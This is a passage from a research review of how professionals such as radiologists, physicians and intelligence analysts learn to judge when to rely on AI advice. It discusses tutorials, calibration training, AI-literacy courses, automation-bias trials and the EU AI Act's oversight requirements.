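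Radiologists would therefore need to know which kinds of image the new version reads better and which it reads worse, so a vendor's notice that it is more accurate would not be enough. Because the 2023 method finds and describes regions automatically, a hospital could run it again after each update, provided it had enough recent cases with confirmed outcomes. Collecting these cases could take months, and until then radiologists would be working with an outdated understanding of the system.

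### Telling users about limitations

Most product tutorials are simpler than this, with a few examples and some warnings. In their 2026 experiment on skin lesions, Ventura and colleagues compared five versions of such a tutorial. One gave no examples of the AI's predictions. Three gave two examples each, with the AI confident in both, one or neither. The fifth also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

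The demonstration of limitations affected how people rated the AI's individual predictions, but only compared with the group that saw no examples. It made no reliable difference to their questionnaire answers about the system as a whole once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as general readiness to trust AI. Seeing confident examples instead of unconfident ones made no difference either. Over the 15 cases, people's ratings came no closer to the AI's actual performance, which is unsurprising because they never learned the correct diagnoses.

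In Ventura and colleagues' study, the introduction and the set of lesions people saw mattered about equally to their case-by-case trust ratings, and neither mattered much. The set of lesions explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in those ratings, and the introduction added 5.4 per cent. They conclude that the cases mattered more, because on their measure of calibration the set of lesions accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation and the introduction added about 3 per cent. But that measure is the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's performance on the lesions that person saw, so it would differ between sets even if everyone gave identical ratings. The study also measured only what people thought of the predictions, so it can't show whether any version of the introduction would have improved their decisions.

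### Correcting people's view of themselves

The other estimate in the decision rule is the analyst's own chance of being right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) tested whether a tutorial could correct that estimate. The 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI's advice and answered again. They did two sets of six questions, with four more questions in between. After each set, they guessed how many they had got right. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each set.

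Half of the participants used the four questions in between as a tutorial. They saw the correct answers, and when they had chosen wrongly, they read why the correct answer was right and theirs was not. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so these participants could see its mistakes as well as their own. The other half answered the same questions without feedback.

In the first set, 101 of the 249 people overrated their score. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent among people who judged their score correctly. The people who overrated their score also got fewer questions right, 45 per cent compared with 61 per cent. He and colleagues connect this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their competence.

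The next table shows how people who had misjudged their first score did before and after the tutorial.

| | Underrated themselves (37 people) | Overrated themselves (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched to right advice when wrong at first | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept right answers against wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

The tutorial seems to have helped people who overrated themselves and harmed those who underrated themselves, though only the harm met the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people who underrated themselves became overconfident after learning that they were better than they had thought and seeing the AI fail.

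However, much of this pattern could have appeared without any tutorial. With only six questions, people who score higher than they guessed have often been lucky, and those who score lower have often been unlucky. That luck is unlikely to repeat, so both groups' scores should move towards the study average of 57 per cent, as they did. The same problem affects the finding that people estimated their own scores more accurately after the tutorial, with an average error of 1.14 questions instead of 1.67, because the analysis included only people who had guessed wrongly the first time. A fair test would compare them with people who had misjudged themselves by as much but had no tutorial. The study compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set.

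So the evidence that this kind of tutorial harms modest people and helps overconfident ones is weaker than it looks. The researchers still give sensible advice, which is that tutorials should show the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both the person and the AI.

### Calibrating confidence case by case

To settle a particular disagreement with the AI, analysts need to know how sure to be about that case, not just how good they are overall. If the AI's confidence and the analyst's are both well calibrated, the analyst can follow whichever is more confident. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure of one diagnosis and the AI is 70 per cent sure of another. The analyst should keep the first diagnosis, unless people who feel 80 per cent sure of such cases are right only 60 per cent of the time.

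Ma and colleagues studied this by asking people to judge from census details, such as age, education and occupation, whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. In their first study, 94 people made these judgements with an AI. Those whose confidence was worse calibrated made more mistakes both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Displaying the AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance and left accuracy unchanged. One would expect this pattern if people simply became less willing to accept advice.

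The second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of improving calibration. One group had to say which details pointed to the opposite answer and why they might be wrong. Another group bet coins on their answers. The third group practised on 20 cases first. After each case, they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and then they saw a chart of their accuracy at each level of confidence. All three groups answered more accurately than a group with no help, but only the first and third became better calibrated. Arguing against their own answers took people more mental effort. The group with no help was the worst calibrated, yet its members rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the first and third groups rated theirs, which is a reason for trainers not to ask trainees to judge their own calibration.

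For the third study, the researchers chose practice with feedback and tested it on 117 people who then worked with an AI. Calibration improved, and when people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. Their overall rate of agreement with the AI didn't change. Under-reliance fell and final accuracy rose, but over-reliance did not fall.

These results are more encouraging than those from the logic questions because the researchers randomly assigned people to the training and compared them with an untrained group. But the trained group had also practised on 20 extra cases with correct answers, and in the second study this practice made people more accurate without the AI. The researchers counted every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI had been right, so better unaided judgement would reduce measured under-reliance even if people used the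 AI no better. The shift towards whichever of the two was more confident is better evidence that people used the AI better, because it covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed.

Professionals may need this training too. Ma and colleagues cite research that found no consistent link between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions. The method requires cases with known answers and an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy. In the income task, the AI was right on 6 of 10 cases where its confidence averaged 60 per cent and on 9 of 10 where it averaged 90 per cent. Few commercial systems will be this well calibrated.

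### Knowing when not to answer

Analysts can sometimes withhold judgement instead of choosing between their own answer and the AI's. A radiologist can ask for another scan, and an intelligence officer can report that the evidence is insufficient. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether access to AI advice makes people less likely to admit that they don't know. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total, none of whom received training.

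The researchers needed advice that was almost always wrong, so that following it couldn't be a sensible way to save effort. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, usually gave a made-up answer. In the first experiment, participants could ask the model each question directly. In the later experiments, they saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier.

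In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3 per cent. Across the conditions where nothing was at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27 per cent without AI to 9 per cent with it. Extra guessing can't explain this fall, because neither a wrong guess nor a refusal counts as correct. The AI must have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake rated theirs at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

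Another experiment, with 843 people, tested whether money would make them more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No money at stake: declined to answer | 32% | 2% |
| No money at stake: correct | 28% | 11% |
| Money at stake: declined to answer | 41% | 8% |
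| Money at stake: correct | 27% | 16% |

Under this payment rule, people should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. At the rates in the table, a typical person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and one with AI about 36 cents. The money made people consult the AI less, on 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3, and answer more accurately when they had access to it. People with access still declined to answer far less often than people without it. The results were similar in a final experiment where advice appeared automatically, as it does in most software for analysts.

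Participants' trust was understandable, because they had no warning that the AI was bad at these questions and no feedback that would have shown it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people would decline to answer so rarely with an AI that is usually right, and whether teaching them how language models fail would help. Trainers could include cases that no one can settle from the evidence given, pair them with a confident AI recommendation, and give trainees credit for saying that the evidence is insufficient. Trainees get no practice at this in a tutorial that only lets them accept or reject the AI's advice.

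Conflicting advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. Participants talked briefly with another person, then predicted how much money that person had given them. They rated their confidence, saw an estimate they believed came from an AI, and predicted again. The researchers had actually set the estimate above or below each participant's own prediction so that it always disagreed. Confidence fell afterwards, most of all among people who rejected the advice.

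AI advice probably had opposite effects on confidence in the film questions and the money predictions because people started from different positions. Many had no answer to the film questions until the AI supplied one, whereas everyone in the money experiment had already committed to a prediction, which the AI then contradicted. An analyst who correctly overrules an AI may therefore become less confident in that judgement. But the money experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence could come from being asked twice.

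Its other result is consistent with the work on calibrating confidence. Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48 per cent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 per cent of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly. People who know when they are likely to be wrong thus seem to take advice more selectively, but the experiment did not try to teach that ability.

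## AI-literacy courses for physicians and intelligence analysts

AI-literacy courses are more general than the lessons described so far, each of which concerned one AI and one task. The European Union's AI Act defines AI literacy as the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its benefits and dangers. A person could meet that definition without being able to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice.

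Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, want teachers to make trust calibration an explicit goal. They write mainly about schools, but the research they cite applies more widely. Some of it found that people with more AI literacy trusted opaque systems less, while other studies found that people who saw more practical value in AI relied on it more. A course that covers both risks and uses could therefore make analysts more or less willing to rely on AI without helping them choose which advice to accept.

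The courses researchers have studied vary greatly in length. Doctors in Pakistan took a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. American medical students heard one lecture and worked through one case with a chatbot. US intelligence analysts watched a 30-minute slide presentation on the visible flaws of AI-generated images. The analysts' course was the shortest and most specific, and it is the only one of the three for which researchers have compared participants' judgement before and after the training.

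### Two trials with trained doctors in Lahore

Researchers led from the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran two trials with doctors who had completed the 20-hour course. The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, began in December 2024 with 60 licensed physicians from several institutions. After the course, the researchers randomly assigned some to use conventional resources and others to use the same resources plus GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that newer models have long since surpassed. Each doctor had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Experts scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

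Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4 per cent and those without it 42.6 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. The model alone scored about 83 per cent, 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Across many experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people improve with an AI that is better than they are, but don't match it.

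The doctors still outperformed the model in 31 per cent of cases, according to the university (LUMS). Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the model seemed to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases and follow the model on the rest would have done better than either the doctors or the model.

The second trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors each had 75 minutes for six cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors were offered the model's ordinary recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had put errors into three of the six. The trial's registration with Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Automation Bias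 in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

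First-choice diagnoses probably suffered more than total scores because of how the graders awarded points. The scoring plan for *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar et al., 2025), registered before the trial, gave doctors points for any plausible diagnosis among three, for evidence supporting or opposing a diagnosis, and for sensible next steps. A doctor who put the wrong disease first could still earn many of these points.

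Both differences are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. According to the medical digest NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other doctors were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases among those who consulted it was nearer 40 points.

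### What the trials can and can't show about training

Neither trial randomised training. Every doctor in both had taken the course, so the first trial measures how access to a language model affects trained doctors, and the second measures how much wrong advice lowers their scores. The second trial suggests that automation bias remains after a 20-hour course, but it does not show whether the course changed it. Untrained doctors might have lost more than the 14 points that trained doctors lost, the same number, or fewer if the course had made its graduates more comfortable with ChatGPT.

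To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give some doctors in each group right advice and others wrong advice. Akhtar et al. calculated that their planned sample of 50 doctors could detect a loss of 8 points. Detecting an 8-point difference between the losses of trained and untrained doctors would take about 200 doctors, because there would be four groups instead of two and each would have to be twice as large.

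The size of the bias is also uncertain, because the comparison group received correct advice rather than none. A doctor who spots a planted error and ignores ChatGPT has shown no automation bias, but must solve the case without the help that doctors in the other group had. In the first trial, such help raised scores by about 28 points per case, as much as the estimated loss on the flawed cases in the second trial. The match may be a coincidence, since the doctors were different and the cases may have been too. The flawed recommendations may also have been partly useful. Some doctors very probably did believe the wrong advice, because the errors were subtle and most doctors consulted the model. To measure how many, the researchers would have to count the doctors who wrote down the planted diagnosis, or add a group with no AI.

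The doctors also did not answer before seeing the advice, so nobody can calculate the two reliance rates or d', or tell whether the doctors distinguished right advice from wrong.

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, offers a rough comparison with untrained doctors. It tested 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine and found that access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, they scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent. These doctors therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between themselves and the model, compared with about 70 per cent for the trained doctors in Lahore. Drawing on recent work of this kind, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary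 Care Consultations* suggests that language models may help more when doctors also receive AI-literacy training.

That may be right, but besides training, the two trials differed in their doctors and in the version of the model they used. The doctors in Lahore also scored over 30 points lower without AI, so they had more to gain and perhaps more reason to defer to it. Closing the gap isn't in itself a sign of good judgement, because a doctor who copied every answer from the model would close it completely. The two Lahore trials found a large gain from good advice and a large loss from bad advice. One would expect this if the course made doctors readier to accept advice, but also if it had no effect and they were ready to accept advice anyway.

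The Lahore researchers have since run a third trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tests prompts shown alongside the advice. It too recruited only doctors who already had AI training.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

The second Lahore trial can't show that doctors are especially vulnerable to wrong diagnoses from AI, because it had no group that received the same diagnoses from a human source. A junior doctor may well adopt a confident but mistaken diagnosis from a consultant too.

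Accepting wrong advice harms patients whatever the cause, but the cause affects what a course should teach. If doctors accept wrong suggestions equally from colleagues and from software, practice in checking any suggestion against the clinical findings may help more than lessons on how language models work. If AI advice misleads them more, perhaps because it is fluent and always available, lessons about AI are more worth their time. An experiment could settle this fairly cheaply by giving doctors identical advice, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI.

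As in the worked example of reliance, a doctor's choice between the AI's answer and their own matters only when one is right and the other wrong. The second Lahore trial deliberately made the AI wrong in half of one group's cases, to test whether the doctors could still be right. That is a sensible way to find a weakness, but it gives little evidence of the advice's overall value, because a hospital would soon stop using an AI that was wrong in half of all cases. If the AI were wrong in one case in 20, the same loss of about 28 points on each flawed case would lower the average score by about 1.4 points, and the gain on the other cases could easily outweigh that.

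Cases where the doctor and the AI are both wrong are the hardest for a course to address. The doctor cannot reach the right answer by choosing between the two, so knowing more about AI can at best help the doctor realise that the case needs a specialist or another test.

### A lecture and one case for medical students

Medical schools can teach AI literacy before students see patients. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tried an exercise with 185 second-year medical students in the United States. The students first heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then read a case in a web application, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Finally, they rated how much the AI had influenced their reasoning.

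After students used the chatbot, accuracy improved for 65, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done worst before using it gained most. Some of their gain may reflect bad luck on the first attempt, as in the tutorial on logic questions.

Students whose accuracy had changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy had not. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students didn't appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful influence. The ratings only weakly support this, because students were rating how much the AI had influenced them, not whether the influence was good, and those who had changed their rankings were right to report more influence. A better question would have been how likely they now thought it was that their first-choice diagnosis was right.

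Like the Lahore doctors, all the students had the same training, so the exercise can't isolate the lecture's effect. Teachers can, however, use the before-and-after rankings to show students where the chatbot led them to abandon a good answer. Hayden and colleagues recommend that a faculty member lead such a discussion afterwards, which would provide the feedback on individual decisions that a lecture lacks.

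### Thirty minutes on AI-generated images

The best direct test of a short course for intelligence analysts measured a different skill, telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues recruited 32 analysts who worked for the US government for *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026). Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online presentation and then judged another 40. They had no time limit and averaged 27 seconds per image.

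The presentation showed 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, and grouped the signs of AI into five kinds:

- bodies that are wrong, such as malformed hands
- surfaces that look waxy or too cinematic
- objects that couldn't work, including garbled text
- shadows, reflections or perspective that break the laws of physics
- scenes that make no historical or cultural sense

The real photographs contained ordinary flaws, such as compression artifacts, so that analysts would learn not to treat every flaw as proof that an image was AI-generated. The presenter also warned them against relying on any single sign.

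To allow for differences between images, the researchers divided them into two sets. One group of analysts judged Set A before the training and Set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy from 72 per cent by 9 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 15.4). Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on real images (0.7 to 27.7) but by only 4 points on AI-generated images, which could be due to chance (−5.8 to 13.8). The researchers therefore conclude that the training mainly stopped analysts from mistaking real photographs for fakes.

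The paper's figures suggest a different conclusion. The estimates from its statistical model give each group's accuracy on each set, to within a point or two because of rounding.

| | Set A, before | Set A, after | Set B, before | Set B, after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 72% | 78% | 68% | 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real images | 67% | 71% | 61% | 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated images | 78% | 87% | 77% | 84% | 8 points |

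The group that began with Set A went from 72 to 73 per cent, a gain of 1 point. The group that began with Set B went from 68 to 78 per cent, a gain of 10. The reported effect of 9 points is the difference between those gains. But both groups had the training, so subtracting one gain from the other removes any benefit from it. The subtraction leaves twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets, because one group moved from the easier set to the harder one while the other moved the opposite way. Averaging the two gains instead gives an estimated training effect of about 5.5 points overall, most of which comes from AI-generated images.

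Another analysis in the same paper supports this reading. Kamali and colleagues calculated d' and the criterion before and after training, this time averaging over the two groups. Here d' measures how well analysts told AI-generated images from real ones, and the criterion measures how ready they were in general to call an image AI-generated. Training raised d' by 0.36, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.003). The criterion moved by 0.12 towards calling images AI-generated, which could be chance. The percentages in the table give almost the same changes, 0.38 and 0.11. If the improvement had come mainly from real images, the criterion would have moved the other way.

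The paper reports a gain of 39.8 points on portraits and a loss of 11.6 points on full-body pictures, and suggests that the training drew attention to skin texture, which is easy to see in a portrait. But these figures are also differences between the two groups' gains, so they may only show that the portraits in one set were much easier than those in the other.

Even by the smaller estimate, analysts became better at recognising AI-generated images without becoming worse on real ones. That is better than the earlier training that Kamali and colleagues describe, which made people nearly 20 points better at spotting AI-generated faces but 5 points less accurate on real ones. In the terms of the worked example, the half-hour presentation was closer to a course in discrimination than to one in suspicion. The number of examples may have mattered, since in another study they cite, a written checklist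 of signs with no pictures or feedback made no significant difference.

The study had no untrained control group, so it can't separate the effect of the presentation from the effect of having already judged 40 images. Practice alone probably taught the analysts little, because they got no feedback. The second test came right after the presentation, so the study didn't measure how long the improvement lasted.

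### Would this help analysts judge AI advice?

The analysts in Kamali and colleagues' task judged the images themselves, without an AI recommending an answer, so the study didn't measure reliance on AI or trust calibration. Applying its result to AI advice requires an inference, which is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others.

The case for training analysts to judge images unaided is most convincing when they work with software that detects AI-generated images. These detectors often fail after someone crops or compresses a picture, which is common on social media, and a detector trained on images from one generator may miss images from another. An analyst who is better at judging the picture unaided has a better basis for overruling the detector. Such training improves one of the two estimates in the decision rule by making the analyst more likely to be right, but it wouldn't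 teach the analyst when the detector is likely to fail.

The step is harder to justify for written advice. A malformed hand is visible in the image, but a summary may look normal even when the language model has left out an important report. The analyst has to go back to the reports to find the omission. Similarly, a physician has to check the test results to find that a fluent diagnosis rests on a misread one. Practice in noticing surface flaws could do harm if analysts came to treat polished text as reliable.

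Lessons about visible flaws also go out of date. The images came from generators current in 2024, and developers have since removed many of the flaws the presentation described. An agency that used the presentation today would have to collect new examples and test its analysts on new images, much as a hospital would have to repeat a tutorial after a software update.

Despite their professional experience, the analysts had done no better than the general public before training. Half an hour of well-chosen examples taught them some of this skill. A modest lesson is that trainers who want analysts to catch wrong AI advice could also teach from examples, collecting many real failures of the system in use and correct output that looks suspicious. That would be closer to the tutorials on a particular AI's weak spots than to a general course.

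### The case for training every analyst

Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues for a general course all the same. All-source analysts combine every kind of intelligence, from intercepted messages to satellite pictures, and increasingly receive material that AI has already collected, sorted or interpreted. Ellison says that they don't need to learn to build or operate these tools, but do need to be able to ask three sets of questions about what comes out of them:

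- What kinds of question can this tool address, and are they relevant to what the decision-maker needs to know?
- What data did its developers train it on, and are those data similar enough to the data in the present case?
- What does its output actually represent (a description, an estimate, a classification or a causal relationship), and what limits its reliability?

The second set bears most directly on appropriate reliance. A tool trained on one country's military exercises may be accurate on average but a poor guide to another country's, and an analyst who knows this can lower their estimate of its accuracy in that case. However, the question helps only if the analyst can get an answer. Developers may not disclose their training data, and a busy analyst may have no way to check.

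Ellison distinguishes two kinds of output that call for different amounts of training. What Ellison calls AI-facilitated output is work that analysts could do themselves, but more slowly, such as sorting a large collection of messages. Analysts can check a sample by hand, and a written procedure requiring this may be enough. AI-generated output comes from patterns that no analyst could have found unaided, so there is no human version to compare it with. Ellison would therefore devote most of the training to AI-generated output.

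The division is useful because it shows where a trainer can offer feedback. Analysts who check a sample of sorted messages learn how often the tool is wrong. They may have to wait for events to learn whether an AI-generated forecast was right. Some intelligence questions concern situations without precedent, where Ellison doubts that AI will be much use and expects analysts to rely on their traditional training in reasoning under uncertainty.

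Ellison wants AI literacy to be a professional baseline for all analysts, not a specialism. The experts who build and run these tools may have a financial or professional interest in making them seem impressive, so other analysts shouldn't simply defer to them. Younger analysts, who grew up with digital technology, may also trust the tools' output too readily. These are reasonable arguments for teaching everyone, but Ellison doesn't support them with a trial of such a course. Evidence from medicine gives some reason for doubt, since the Lahore doctors had studied how to evaluate AI output critically and the seeded errors still lowered their scores.

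By mid-2026, there was also a broader warning within the US intelligence community that generative AI changes analysis before anyone reaches a judgement. A language model can suggest how to frame a problem, which hypotheses to consider and which reports matter. An analyst may then reject the model's conclusion but keep its framing, without noticing that they could have asked a different question. Measures of how often analysts accept or reject advice would not detect this. If many analysts use the same model, they may also arrive at the same mainstream interpretation. Junior analysts who take their questions to a chatbot also miss some of the discussions with senior colleagues that would have taught them to analyse.

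Those who give this warning still want literacy training on invented facts, bias and overconfidence in AI output. They also want changes to working practice, such as recording what the AI contributed, requiring colleagues to argue the opposite case, using more than one model and reviewing past mistakes. It makes sense not to rely on a course alone, because an individual analyst can learn to doubt a recommendation but can't easily see which hypotheses never came up.

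### What European law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act also addresses AI literacy. It originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy (quoted in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Since 27 July, organisations have instead had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff (quoted in a 9am.works guide for freelancers).

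Employers' duty to develop their staff's AI literacy under the EU AI Act is weaker than before but still applies. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that employers don't have to guarantee that every individual reaches a certain level of competence. A hospital in the EU whose radiologists use AI must therefore do something to develop their knowledge of it, but doesn't have to show that each one can recognise wrong advice.

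Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, is more specific. It requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article terms automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

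Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments postponed these duties, so they are not yet in force. Systems that count as high-risk because of their use, in areas such as employment and law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027 to meet the human-oversight requirements, which are unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices, has until August 2028. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so many of the intelligence analysts whom Ellison has in mind fall outside it.

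Hospitals thus have more than a year to decide what competence and training should mean for a radiologist or physician who oversees an AI. Because Article 14 emphasises awareness, they might settle for a lecture on automation bias, but warnings alone did little in the Berlin experiments or in Peters and Scharlau's. A hospital that wants more than formal compliance would do better to have staff practise on cases where the AI is sometimes wrong, and to record how often they accept its right and wrong recommendations.

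## How professional experience changes the use of AI advice

Two kinds of experience could protect analysts from wrong AI advice and reduce how much practice they need with it. Experience in the field, such as years of reading mammograms, makes an analyst more likely to be right without the AI. Experience with AI may help an analyst judge when it is likely to be wrong. Analysts don't always have both. A radiologist with 20 years of practice may be new to AI, while a first-year resident may use it every day.

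### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

The usual benchmark is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, the researchers showed a rating that they had chosen themselves but presented as an AI's. The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

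| | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice. Dratsch was surprised that wrong AI suggestions affected even them. They still did more than twice as well as the inexperienced group when the suggestion was wrong, but the two groups did almost equally well when it was right. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI gets right would therefore not notice the difference.

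Based on these figures, d', a measure of how well each group told right suggestions from wrong ones, was roughly 0 for the inexperienced radiologists, 0.2 for the moderately experienced and 0.8 for the very experienced. This assumes that every incorrect rating after a wrong suggestion was a copy of that suggestion. The very experienced radiologists' ratings matched right suggestions as often as the other groups' did, so they were not just more suspicious of the AI. But they may have been more accurate to begin with, rather than better at judging the AI.

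The experiment can't settle this because the researchers didn't compare the results with readings made without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes. Without that comparison, the drop of about 60 points in the inexperienced group includes the loss of correct advice and so overstates the harm, as in the second Lahore trial.

The opening run of right suggestions may have made matters worse. Under the counting rule for updating beliefs, it would raise a radiologist's estimate of the AI's accuracy from, say, 70 per cent (7 out of 10) to 85 per cent (17 out of 20). The AI was right only 70 per cent of the time in the 40 cases that followed, so the radiologist would have expected half as many errors as there were. The experiment had no group without the run, so its contribution is unknown. Long runs of right advice are normal with a good system, but the advice that followed in this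 experiment was wrong unusually often.

Older research also gives little reason to rely on seniority. Experienced pilots grew complacent too, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can lead knowledgeable users into even obvious errors. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), a pilot study with 92 radiologists, found that they tended to follow both right and wrong suggestions on mammograms. Showing some of them a video about the limitations of medical AI beforehand made little difference.

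### Where experience did protect

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, included the comparison that the mammogram experiment lacked. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan twice, with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one healthy vessel. Before the radiologists started, the researchers showed them five examples of correct marks, partly to build trust in the system.

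| | Wrongly marked vessels rated certainly normal, without AI → with AI | Aneurysms found, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (3 residents) | 63% → 23% | 69% → 100% |
| Moderately experienced (3 radiologists) | 60% → 47% | 97% → 97% |
| Very experienced (3 neuroradiologists) | 63% → 63% | 94% → 97% |

The residents benefited most from the AI's correct marks but were also misled most by its wrong ones. They recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the 30 false findings they assessed, compared with 9 without the AI. The neuroradiologists' ratings of the same vessels hardly changed. Each group had only three people, so one unusually careful neuroradiologist could account for much of the difference between the groups, but the mammogram experiment found a difference in the same direction.

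The Munich study tested only false alarms. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an eye-tracking study in which readers typically found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI had missed the cancer. They also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. Knowing what a harmless loop in a blood vessel looks like lets someone reject a false mark on it, but doesn't help them with a part of the image they barely look at.

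A few years of training can make a large difference to how well trainees handle wrong AI advice. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimate was right for some residents and deliberately wrong for others. Residents in their first three years chose the correct next step in 45.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3 per cent when it was right. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, scored 89.3 and 90.7 per cent in the two conditions.

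The senior residents also recognised which estimates were wrong. On a confidence scale from 1 to 5, they typically gave right estimates a 5 and wrong ones a 1, while the junior residents gave them a 4 and a 3 respectively.

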